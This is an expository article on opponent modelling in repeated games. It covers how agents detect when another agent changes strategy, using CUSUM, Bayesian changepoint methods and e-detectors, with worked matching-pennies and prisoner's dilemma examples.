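# Cautious play against agents that change: detecting shifts in behaviour and the risk of acting on stale models

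## When another agent changes and the model of it does not

Opponent modelling means predicting another agent's behaviour from its past behaviour and choosing one's own actions to suit the prediction. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers study it mostly with computer programs, but the same problem arises with people. A poker program that has learned how often a certain player bluffs can win more from that player than a program that treats everyone alike. A tutoring system can fit its exercises to a student's habits, and an AI assistant can work from stored notes about its user. All of them rely on the other agent behaving as before, but poker players change style, students improve, and users change their minds. A model that was accurate when the agent learned it but no longer fits is called stale, and using it can do more harm than having no model.

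In this field, an "opponent" is any other agent whose behaviour affects the outcome, whether a rival, a partner or a user. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way.

### Two small games

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each choose Heads or Tails at the same time. The agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent's payoff is the reverse, so the game is zero-sum. In a repeated game, the same players play round after round. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and the rule can be random, such as "Heads with probability 0.8". A strategy is stationary if the rule stays the same over time.

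If the agent plays Heads with probability x and the opponent plays Heads with probability y, the agent's average payoff per round is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), an expression that also appears in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024). If the opponent plays Heads 80% of the time, the second factor is 0.6, and the agent earns most by making the first factor as large as possible, which means always playing Heads. This is the best response, the strategy that earns most if the model of the opponent is right. It earns an average of 0.6 per round, while copying the opponent's 80% would earn only 0.36. After a hundred rounds of always playing Heads, the agent is about 60 ahead.

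Then the opponent switches to 20% Heads. The agent still plays Heads every time, so it now loses 0.6 a round, and after another hundred rounds it has lost everything it gained. An agent that knew of the switch would play Tails and keep earning 0.6 a round, which is 1.2 more than the agent with the stale model gets.

An agent without any model could have tossed a coin. That sets x to one half, so the first factor is zero and the agent earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, both before and after the switch. This is the safe strategy, or maximin strategy, which has the best guaranteed payoff. In two-player zero-sum games it is also an equilibrium strategy, part of a pair in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The payoff at that equilibrium is the value of the game, which is 0 here. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that a player who sticks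 to equilibrium against a fixed weak opponent gives up everything a best response would have gained. In the example, that is 0.6.

The risk on the other side can be measured as exploitability, which *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Always playing Heads has a worst-case payoff of −1, against an opponent who always plays Tails, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. The coin toss has exploitability 0. More generally, a best response to a fixed opponent can be highly exploitable if the model behind it is wrong, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out for poker. Always playing Heads was just as exploitable during the hundred profitable rounds, before the switch turned part of that exposure into losses.

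Matching pennies leaves no room for cooperation, which the prisoner's dilemma does. Each player cooperates or defects, and Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, use these payoffs, with the agent's listed first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

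The 4 is the temptation to defect and the 0 is the sucker's payoff. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, the best strategy depends on the opponent's rule. Against Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, steady cooperation is best and earns 3 a round. Against a player who always defects, a strategy the literature calls Bully, the best response is to defect and earn 1 a round. Defecting is also the safe strategy, since it earns at least 1 a round against anyone.

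In the prisoner's dilemma, a stale model can make an agent too trusting or too cautious. An agent that keeps cooperating after a Tit-for-Tat partner has turned into a Bully gets 0, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting. If it keeps defecting after a Bully has switched to Tit-for-Tat, both players get 1 when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Excessive caution therefore hurts both players, whereas in matching pennies the opponent keeps whatever the cautious player fails to win.

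### How opponents change

Tit-for-Tat may cooperate in one round and defect in the next, but it counts as stationary because the rule linking its move to the previous round never changes. Whether an opponent has changed therefore depends partly on what the agent's model records. If the agent only counts how often its partner cooperates, the count will shift with the agent's own behaviour, and the agent may mistake that for a change in the partner. Recording both players' last moves as well would show that the partner is following one fixed rule.

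The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues divides real changes into slow adaptation, where the strategy can move only a small distance between one round and the next, and abrupt adaptation, where that distance has no limit. The standard abrupt case is a switching opponent, which follows one stationary strategy and then suddenly another, without the agent being told when. Drift is the gradual case, and no single round marks the change. Suppose the matching-pennies opponent slides from 80% Heads to 20% over a hundred rounds, 0.6 percentage points at a time. The always-Heads agent makes money for the first fifty rounds and loses about the same amount in the next fifty. Its total ends roughly where it was before the slide, but it is now losing 0.6 a round.

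Some opponents change because they are learning too. The survey describes this as a moving target, because each agent's best strategy depends on the other's and both keep changing. An opponent who learns from a long run of Heads will switch to playing only Tails, and the agent then loses 1 a round instead of 0.6. So the loss from a learning opponent tends to be largest where the agent has committed most heavily.

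Other changes are reactions to something the agent did. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn in the 2016 paper that an exploratory move, one made to gain information, may cause the opponent to switch strategy, and not always to the agent's benefit. An opponent can also plan its reaction. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries. A deceiver might play badly for a while to encourage a particular model, then punish the agent for acting on it. This is harder to guard against than a switch at a random time, because the deceiver can wait until the agent has the most at stake.

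### Five ways of dealing with change

The 2017 survey sorts learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with an opponent whose behaviour may change: ignore, forget, respond to target models, learn models, and theory of mind. The categories are ordered from simple to sophisticated assumptions, not by performance, and the survey notes that some algorithms fit more than one.

An agent that ignores change treats its opponent as stationary. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, does this by counting the opponent's past actions and best-responding to their frequencies. After a hundred rounds against the 80% Heads player, it has counted about 80 Heads and 20 Tails. When the player switches to 20%, Heads stays ahead in the overall count for about another hundred rounds. The agent plays Heads all that time and loses the entire 60 it had gained. The recovery takes about as long as the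 good period lasted, so after a thousand good rounds it would have taken about a thousand more.

Algorithms that forget give more weight to recent rounds, either by discounting old observations or by keeping only a window of the latest ones. With a window of twenty rounds, the matching-pennies agent would typically change sides about ten rounds after the switch. With a window of five, it would take only about three. But five rounds is a small sample. Even if nothing has changed, a player who chooses Heads 80% of the time shows a majority of Tails in about 6% of such windows, and the agent then bets the wrong way. The survey describes the same trade-off in gambling-machine problems, where keeping fewer observations makes the estimate noisier and keeping more biases it towards the past.

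An agent can do better if it knows in advance what kinds of opponent to expect, which is the idea behind responding to target models. If a prisoner's dilemma partner alternates among Tit-for-Tat, Bully and Pavlov (a rule that cooperates when both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise), the agent can prepare a response to each and only has to work out which one it is facing. But if the partner switches to a fourth strategy, the agent is left with poor responses. Other methods in this category target the worst possible opponent and play safe.

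An agent can also learn models without starting from a prepared set. It builds a model of the opponent's current strategy, computes a response, and rebuilds the model when the opponent changes. Some of these algorithms store old models, so the agent does not have to relearn a partner who returns to Tit-for-Tat. They all require the opponent to keep the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn it, which the survey calls unrealistic in some settings.

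Theory of mind goes furthest, because the agent models the opponent as someone who is modelling the agent. If the opponent expects the agent to play Bully, Pavlov or randomly, the agent works out the opponent's best response to that expectation, and then its own best response to that. This is the natural way to think about a deceiver, but it takes a lot of computation. In one well-known formulation, the number of planning problems grows as the number of models per level raised to the power of the number of levels, so ten models and three levels give about a thousand problems, each of them hard.

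### Cautious updating and cautious acting

The five categories describe how an agent forms its view of the opponent. How much the agent risks on that view is largely a separate choice, and "cautious" can refer to either. Cautious updating means slowly changing the model, or the strategy learned from experience, while cautious acting means limiting what the agent can lose if the model is wrong.

A well-known learning rule shows how much the two can differ. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, introduced "Win or Learn Fast", or WoLF, which the survey places under "forget". The agent gradually adjusts its strategy towards whatever currently gives the highest payoff, taking smaller steps when it is winning than when it is losing. It counts as winning if its current strategy gets a higher payoff against the opponent's current play than an equilibrium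 strategy would. When the equilibrium is unknown, the agent's average strategy so far is used for the comparison instead. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, explains the difference in step size by an expectation that other players will probably change when things seem "too good to be true".

WoLF was designed to reduce the cycling that occurs when two learners keep adapting to each other, and it does. Bowling had two copies of a plain step-by-step learner play matching pennies for a million rounds, and their strategies circled the 50/50 equilibrium without settling. With WoLF, and losing steps twice the size of winning steps, the swings shrank. Bowling also proved that, in two-player games with two actions each, an idealised version with vanishingly small steps always converges to an equilibrium. In a game like matching pennies, with the same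 two-to-one ratio, each full cycle near the equilibrium cuts the players' distance from it to a quarter of what it was.

WoLF gives no lasting protection against the 80% Heads player, though. Suppose for simplicity that the agent can always tell which direction is better, and that it moves one percentage point per round when winning and two when losing. Starting from 50/50, it reaches 100% Heads after fifty rounds and is then exactly as exploitable as an agent that jumped there at once. Bowling counts it as a merit that WoLF changes only the speed of learning, so the learner still ends at the full best response against a fixed opponent. When the opponent switches to 20% Heads, the agent loses 0.6 in the next round. The faster steps do help from there. The agent gets back to 50/50 in 25 rounds and loses about 8 on the way, whereas with one-point steps it would have taken fifty rounds and lost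 about 15.

An agent could instead play Heads no more than 75% of the time, however sure it is of its model. It then earns 0.3 a round while the model holds and loses 0.3 a round after the switch, and no opponent can take more than 0.5 a round from it on average. This strategy is a hedged response, meaning one between the best response and the safe strategy. Its guarantee holds even if the agent never notices the change, but while the model holds, it earns only half what the best response would. An agent that hedges can also update its model quickly. The worrying combination is updating slowly while playing the full best response, because an agent that is cautious about new evidence then keeps relying fully on a model that has already failed.

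Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested how a WoLF learner copes with switches in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted 1,000 rounds, and in each round the opponent had a 1%, 1.5% or 2% chance of drawing a new strategy from Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully. Averaged over a hundred runs, the learner earned about 1.63 a round, while an agent that knew of every switch and responded at once earned about 2.32. Part of that gap is due to exploration, since the learner made random moves at a fixed rate of 20%. But its score barely changed between the highest switching rate and the lowest. If it had been catching up between switches, it should have done better at the lowest rate, where it had twice as long on average to adapt.

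In the matching pennies example, suppose the agent has just seen the 80% Heads player show Tails. An unchanged player does this one round in five, and even three Tails in a row are weak evidence of a change. The agent has to keep playing while it gathers more evidence, so it must decide how much to stake on the full best response, which will earn 0.6 or lose 0.6 depending on whether the player has changed. If it retreats to the coin toss instead, it is safe from any opponent but can't profit from one, and it must then decide when, and on what evidence, to trust a model again.

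## How quickly a change in behaviour can be detected

Three Tails in a row from the 80% Heads player could be chance or the start of a new strategy. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A detector follows a stream of observations and raises an alarm once they give enough evidence that the process behind them has changed. It can fail by raising a false alarm, when nothing has changed, or by responding too late. The change point is the moment behaviour switches, and the detection delay is the number of rounds from then until the alarm.

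### Adding up the evidence

The standard detector is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose for now that the agent knows both the old behaviour, 80% Heads, and the new one, 20% Heads. Each action's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new behaviour divided by its probability under the old, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for Tails and 1/4 for Heads. After every action, CUSUM adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running score, so each Tails adds ln 4 (about 1.39) and each Heads subtracts the same amount. If the score would drop below zero, the test resets it to zero. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

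The reset prevents old observations from delaying detection. Without it, a hundred rounds of mostly Heads would push the score about sixty steps below zero, and after a switch it would take another hundred rounds to return to zero. Fictitious play has the same problem because it uses counts from all past rounds. An older method, the Shewhart chart, judges each observation by itself. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this discards the information in earlier observations, which matters most when the change is small. In matching pennies, the chart would have to raise an alarm at every Tails or at none.

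Xie and colleagues show how the threshold affects detection in a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the rise is far too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112.

For the matching-pennies player, counting steps gives both the false-alarm rate and the delay, because Tails raises the score by ln 4 and Heads lowers it by the same amount, though never below zero. Suppose the alarm is set at five net steps, and let d(k) be the average number of rounds the score takes to get from k steps to k + 1. While the player is unchanged, Tails comes up one round in five on average, so d(0) = 1/0.2 = 5. From any higher k, one round passes, and with probability 0.8 the score falls a step and has to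 climb back to k before it can reach k + 1. Hence d(k) = 1 + 0.8 × [d(k − 1) + d(k)], which simplifies to d(k) = 5 + 4d(k − 1). The five steps take 5, 25, 105, 425 and 1,705 rounds on average, so the mean time to a false alarm is 2,265 rounds.

After the switch, Tails has probability 0.8, and the same reasoning gives d(0) = 1.25 and d(k) = 1.25 + 0.25d(k − 1). The steps now take 1.25, 1.56, 1.64, 1.66 and 1.67 rounds, so the mean delay is about 7.8 rounds if the score starts from zero. Detection is slowest from zero, which is also the usual starting point because an unchanged player's score is zero about three-quarters of the time. The always-Heads agent loses 0.6 points a round until it detects the switch, or about 4.7 points over the mean delay, whereas the coin toss would have lost nothing.

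| Alarm at (net steps) | Mean rounds to a false alarm | Mean delay after the switch | Mean loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

Each extra step in the alarm threshold makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds less than two rounds to the delay. Lowering the threshold from five steps to three saves 2 points per switch, but false alarms then occur every 135 rounds. If the agent responds to each false alarm with ten rounds of coin tossing, it loses 6 points. On these figures, the lower threshold is better only against a player who switches more than about twice per hundred rounds.

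Subtler switches take longer to detect. If the player moves to 40% Heads instead of 20%, the same detector needs about 16 rounds on average. If the player moves to 60% Heads, the detector's score tends to fall back towards zero, and the alarm takes about 74 rounds. But these longer delays don't lead to larger losses. At 40% Heads the agent loses only 0.2 points a round, about 3.3 in all, and at 60% always playing Heads is still profitable.

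This works so well because of a coincidence in the example. The always-Heads agent gains one point for each Heads and loses one for each Tails, so the CUSUM score, counted in steps, equals how far the agent has fallen below its best total so far. An alarm at five steps is therefore a rule to stop after a five-point drop, and no new behaviour, even all Tails, can make the agent fall further before the alarm. In most games the evidence for a change and the harm it does are separate quantities, so a change can be both harmful and hard to detect.

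### The limit on speed

A detector can catch a change faster when the new behaviour differs more from the old. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an action when the actions come from the new behaviour. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under the new behaviour times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero only if the two behaviours are the same. For the switch from 80% to 20% Heads, it is 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.83 per round.

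In the classical result, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly ln(T)/D, where T is the mean time to a false alarm and D is the divergence of the new behaviour from the old. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up, explains ln(T) as the evidence the detector must collect to keep false alarms that rare, and D as the average evidence each observation supplies. Gary Lorden laid the foundation in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to treat the trade-off between delay and false alarms as a worst-case problem, and showed that CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become ever rarer.

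The formula is an approximation for high thresholds. In the running example, it gives ln(2,265)/0.83, or about 9.3 rounds, but the exact delay is 7.8. The gap stays near 1.5 rounds at any threshold, so it matters less as the threshold rises.

The divergence shrinks quickly as the two behaviours become more alike. Between 80% and 60% Heads it is about 0.10, an eighth of its value for the full switch. For small changes it is roughly proportional to the square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests this in a simulated soccer game on a five-by-four grid, where an attacker follows a timid policy for a small share of its play and an equilibrium policy for the rest. Detection times grew as one over the square of that share, as the theory predicts.

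An opponent can avoid detection for a long time by changing its behaviour only slightly, though in many games a small change also gains it little per round. The agent's total loss before it detects the change depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

### A running probability of change

Unlike a CUSUM score, a Bayesian detector gives the probability that the opponent has changed, but the agent has to decide beforehand how often it expects changes. The agent usually assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that a change happens in any given round. A hazard rate of 1/100 means an average of a hundred rounds between changes.

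When both behaviours are known, the detector can use a method that goes back to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. Before each round, it moves a hundredth of the probability of "no change yet" over to "changed". This fraction is the hazard rate, the assumed chance of a change in each round. The detector then multiplies the odds of a change by 4 if it sees Tails and divides them by 4 if it sees Heads. Starting from certainty that nothing has changed, five Tails in a row raise the probability of a change to 4%, 17%, 46%, 78% and 93%. With a hazard rate of 1/1,000, three Tails raise it to only 8% and five to 58%. Two agents who see the same actions can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the behaviour has changed, if one expects changes more often than the other. If changes occur at the assumed rate, Shiryaev's method has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false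 alarm.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, removed the need to know the new behaviour. Their algorithm tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. For every possible run length, it keeps a probability and a simple model fitted only to the observations in that run. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies each probability by how likely that run's model made the observation. It then assigns a share of each result, equal to the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, meaning that a change has just happened, and the rest to a run one observation longer. Finally, it rescales the probabilities so that they add to one.

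In the example, a run of a hundred rounds with 80 Heads predicts Tails with about 20% probability. A run of three rounds, all Tails, predicts another Tails with 80% probability, if every rate of Heads seemed equally likely at the start. One more Tails therefore multiplies the odds of the short run against the long one by about four. The agent can forecast the opponent's next action by averaging the predictions of all the runs, so it does not have to wait for an alarm before adjusting its model.

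Adams and MacKay's algorithm assumes that observations between one change and the next are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that behaviour after a change is unrelated to behaviour before it. They tried it on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and the dates of coal-mine disasters, none of which react to the observer. An opponent like Tit-for-Tat does react, so its actions break the independence assumption unless the model takes previous moves into account. If an opponent returns to an old strategy, the algorithm starts learning it from scratch.

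### Betting that nothing has changed

Another family of detectors replaces the hazard rate with a bet. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes all of it each round on the player having switched. The capital quadruples on Tails and shrinks to a quarter on Heads. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, a gambler who gets rich anyway has collected evidence against the assumption behind the odds. The capital is an e-process, a score that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, has an average of at most 1 no matter when one decides to stop.

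Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, lets us use the capital as an alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ, no matter how long the game lasts. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. With the alarm set at 1,024 units, which is five quadruplings, the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited number of rounds is at most 1 in 1,024. The bound is exact here because the probability that an unchanged player's Tails ever get five ahead of the Heads is (1/4)⁵. It is looser when the capital can jump past the threshold or the game ends early. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates how much looser it is for a finite number of rounds, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality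 "quite tight" in practice.

Ordinary significance tests do not limit false alarms for an agent that checks its model after every round. A 5% error rate applies to a single look at the data, and an agent that looks often enough will eventually reject an accurate model. Gauthier and colleagues compare this repeated checking to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps testing until something looks significant.

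A single gambler makes a poor change detector, though, because they typically lose nearly everything during a hundred unchanged rounds and then need about another hundred after the switch to get back to one unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new gambler with one unit every round. Raising the alarm when the richest gambler reaches the threshold gives CUSUM again. Raising it when their combined capital reaches the threshold gives the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which is never slower than CUSUM at the same threshold.

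The guarantee is also weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm is now certain to come eventually. Each round adds one new unit and fair bets add nothing on average, so the total cannot average 1,024 before 1,024 rounds have passed. The mean time to a false alarm is therefore guaranteed to be at least 1,024 rounds, and for CUSUM in the example it is 2,265. Shin and colleagues can restore the lifetime guarantee by giving later gamblers smaller stakes, so that all stakes together never exceed one unit, but later changes then take longer to detect. If the gambler of round n starts with 1/(n × (n + 1)), a change after a hundred rounds takes about 11 rounds longer to detect, and a change after ten thousand rounds about 22.

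These guarantees hold whatever the new behaviour is and whenever it begins, and Shin and colleagues even allow for an adversary who watches the data and chooses when to switch. But the agent needs a correct description of the old behaviour. Suppose it estimates from a hundred rounds that the player shows Heads 80% of the time, when the true rate is 75%. An error of that size could easily arise by chance, yet it cuts the mean time to a false alarm with five steps from 2,265 rounds to 716. To be safe, the agent can bet against the broader claim that the player shows Heads at least 70% of the time. The guarantee then covers every rate from 70% up, but each round after the switch provides about a third less evidence, so detection takes about 50% longer.

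Shin and colleagues applied the broader kind of bet to eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points and that the team started out losing by at least a point a game on average. The detector was guaranteed to run for an average of at least a thousand games before a false alarm. It signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

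### When the new behaviour is unknown

The Cavaliers' detector had no information about how good the team would become, and an agent seldom knows what its opponent will switch to. Xie and colleagues describe two common solutions. For every possible change point, the generalised likelihood ratio test finds the new behaviour that best fits the later observations and uses it in the score. The test can adapt to any new behaviour, but the calculation grows with the length of the record, so in practice detectors search only a recent window. The mixture method instead averages the likelihood ratios over many candidate behaviours.

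Averaging over possible new behaviours weakens the evidence for a change. Three Tails in a row are 64 times as probable under a known switch to 20% Heads as under the old behaviour, but only about 31 times as probable if every new rate of Heads is equally likely. However, averaging lets the agent detect changes it had not thought of, including an opponent who becomes even more predictable and offers a larger profit. Gauthier and colleagues tested a mixture in a simulated chase on a ten-by-ten grid, where a predator wandered at random but pursued its prey for an unknown share of the time. The detector averaged over a range of possible shares. Not knowing the true share slowed detection, but the delay still grew as one over the square of that share, as it does when the share is known.

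The old behaviour may be as uncertain as the new one, for instance when the agent has only just met its opponent. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case in which the same set of behaviours is possible before and after the change. Its method scores the record against the single behaviour that best explains all of it, and raises an alarm when even that behaviour explains the record poorly.

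### Testing the model itself

An agent can also test whether its model of the opponent is right at all, instead of testing for a change. A Bayesian comparison of prepared models can't show this, because it only ranks them against each other. If the opponent matches none of them, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the probability.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test a model of another agent without specifying an alternative model. At every step, their algorithm uses the model to generate several imaginary actions to compare with the other agent's real one. It scores the real and imaginary sequences by the same criteria, such as the probability the model assigned to each action. If the real sequence differs too much from the imaginary ones, the algorithm rejects the model. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that after repeated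 rejections, the agent using the model could build a new one or fall back on a default such as the maximin strategy.

The first set of experiments consisted of 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with opponents whose action probabilities varied at random from step to step. The agent's model was correct in half of the interactions. The algorithm rejected a model when the p-value fell below 0.01, and with most of the scoring criteria it made the right decision at nearly every step, even with twenty possible actions. A criterion that compared only overall action frequencies failed to catch wrong models, because all these opponents had about the same frequencies in the long run. In a second set of experiments, with opponents that adapted to the agent in 78 small games, the algorithm usually accepted correct models but missed many wrong ones, because some differences show only in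 situations that the agent's own play never brings about.

The results provide little evidence about stale models. Each model in these experiments was either correct or incorrect throughout, so nobody measured how long the test takes to detect a switch. The test also averages its scores from the first step onwards, so a long run of accurate predictions would weaken the evidence of a recent change. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report the share of steps with a correct decision, which doesn't show how often the test rejects a correct model at least once in a long game.

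*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) presents a test of whether a player chooses actions independently each round from a given mixed strategy. It combines a chi-squared test, which compares the player's action frequencies with those of the strategy, and a runs test, which counts how often the player switches actions to check whether the order looks random. The runs test is meant to catch players such as one who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. This player's frequencies look perfectly balanced, but an opponent who spots the pattern could win every round.

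The test rejected uniform random play for 195 of 500 people who each played fifty rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It detected 168 of the 195 only from the order of their moves. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were following the random strategy, but fifty rounds are too few to establish that, since they could have had patterns too weak for the test to find.

The order of play can also reveal a switch. If the matching-pennies player plays fifty rounds at 80% Heads and then fifty at 20%, the record will contain about fifty Heads and fifty Tails, and the chi-squared test will not distinguish the player from a fair coin. But there will be only about 33 unbroken runs of one side, while a fair coin would give about 51, with a standard deviation of 5. The runs test would normally detect that difference, but it needs a finished sample and does not show when the change happened.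 Ganzfried proposes using it once, after an opening phase of equilibrium play, to decide whether the opponent is worth exploiting, so it would not test for later switches.

### Why drift is harder to catch

All the delays so far assume that the opponent changes abruptly and then stays the same. If the matching-pennies player instead slides from 80% to 20% Heads over a hundred rounds, Heads remains the more likely action for the first fifty, so the CUSUM score tends to fall back to zero during that time. With the alarm set at five steps, the median alarm comes at about round 54, compared with an average of 7.8 rounds after an abrupt switch. Comparing recent windows does not help much, because two neighbouring windows of twenty rounds differ by about 12 percentage points on average in their share of Heads during the slide, and an unchanged player regularly produces differences of that size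 by chance.

In matching pennies the late alarm does little harm, because the agent only starts losing after round fifty. It could do more harm with other payoffs. If a wrong guess lost two points instead of one, always playing Heads would lose points on average against anyone who shows Heads less than two-thirds of the time. Against an opponent who drifted down to 60% and stayed there, the agent would lose an average of 0.2 points a round. The score would still tend towards zero, and the agent would lose about 15 points before an average alarm.

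Experiments outside games also show that gradual changes are harder to detect than abrupt ones. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested a detector on simulated radio interference. The detector found abrupt steps within a few hundred samples, but gradual changes took about ten times as long. When only the amount of traffic shifted, which showed up slowly in the data, it missed the change in about a quarter of the runs. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) found that standard change-point models, including the online Bayesian method, detected the start of a gradual change late and then declared it over too early. An agent that relearned its opponent as soon as the change was declared over would be building its new model on behaviour that was still changing.

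One remedy is to include the transition in the detector. Xie and colleagues review versions of CUSUM designed for an opponent that passes through several temporary phases of unknown length before it settles. These help when the change ends, but a learning opponent may never settle. Gauthier and colleagues analyse detection times only for deviations that stay the same once they begin. In *Test-then-Punish*, where a failed test triggers punishment, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) must choose between two kinds of protection. Their continuous test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but it covers only players who deviate in a constant way. Testing in separate batches handles deviations of any shape but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

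## Algorithms for opponents that switch strategies

To deal with an opponent that switches strategies, an agent needs a model of the opponent, a way to turn that model into a strategy, a change detector to test the model, and a plan for what to do after an alarm. Most algorithms learn a model, play the best response to it, and start again when the model fails a check. They differ mainly in the signal they use for that check.

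Many of these algorithms treat the opponent as part of a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the game's possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state can be the pair of moves both players made in the last round, which gives four states. While the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the transition probabilities stay fixed too, so the agent can estimate them by counting transitions and then calculate its best response. When the opponent switches strategies, the probabilities change and the calculated response becomes stale.

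### Comparing an old model with a new one

In MDP-CL (2014, CL for continuous learning), the agent first explores, for instance by playing at random, until it has learned an MDP. It then plays the best response while learning a second model from the new rounds. Every w rounds it compares the two models. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched, discards the old model and goes back to exploring.

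In matching pennies, the model is a single number, the share of Heads. Suppose the first model is 80%, the window is 25 rounds, and the agent raises an alarm when the share in a new window differs by more than 30 percentage points. If the opponent switches to 20% Heads early in a window, the agent detects it at the end of that window, but after a late switch it has to wait for the next one, because the current window still contains mostly Heads. The delay averages about 25 rounds, during which an agent that always plays Heads loses about 15 points. False alarms occur about once every 68,000 rounds, but a CUSUM detector with the same false alarm rate would need only about 12 rounds to detect the switch.

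The window length, w, involves a trade-off between speed and noise, so the designer has to choose it together with the threshold. *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues) points out that the best value of w is known only after the game is over.

In *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (2021), DiGiovanni and Tewari proposed an algorithm that is related to MDP-CL and has a mathematical guarantee. Their agent divides the game into epochs and compares how often the opponent chose each action in each state during the last two epochs. If the frequencies differ too much, the agent resets its beliefs to those it held at the start of the game. The analysis allows the detector to miss a switch once, because when an opponent switches near the end of an epoch, that epoch looks almost the same as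 the one before it but different from the one after.

### Counting wrong predictions

An agent can test its model of an opponent by using the model to predict the next state and counting the mistakes, so it doesn't need a second model for comparison. DriftER ("drift based on error rate") takes this approach, updating its estimate of the error rate after each prediction and calculating a 95% confidence interval. While the model is right, the upper end of the interval tends to fall, because more data make the estimate more certain. If the upper end rises for n steps in a row, DriftER discards the model and starts learning again. The first version, from 2015, required a rise in only m of the last n steps.

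In matching pennies, the model of the 80% Heads player always predicts Heads. Each Tails raises the upper end and each Heads lowers it, so n rises in a row means n Tails in a row. With n set at five, DriftER gives a false alarm every 3,905 rounds on average against an unchanged player, and takes about 10.3 rounds to detect a switch to 20% Heads. CUSUM with its alarm at six net steps does better on both measures, with 9,090 rounds between false alarms and a delay of 9.4 rounds. A single Heads resets DriftER's count but moves CUSUM back only one step.

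*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) gives a guarantee for DriftER. It assumes that the opponent never switches during a learning phase and that it explores or makes a mistake with probability at most ε in each round. If the number of rounds n is of the order of log δ / log ε, DriftER detects a switch with probability 1 − δ. Setting εⁿ, the chance of n accidental errors in a row, equal to δ gives this formula, so the guarantee seems to limit false alarms over any n rounds. It gives no figure for the delay in detecting a switch. For an opponent that deviates 20% of the time and a δ of one in a thousand, n is about five.

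An error count can also miss a change. If the player moves from 80% Heads to 100%, the predictions improve and the count raises no alarm. This is harmless in matching pennies, where the best response stays the same, but in other games the best response to a more predictable opponent might be different. The agent's own play can also hide a switch, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed another algorithm, R-max#, to keep returning to exploration.

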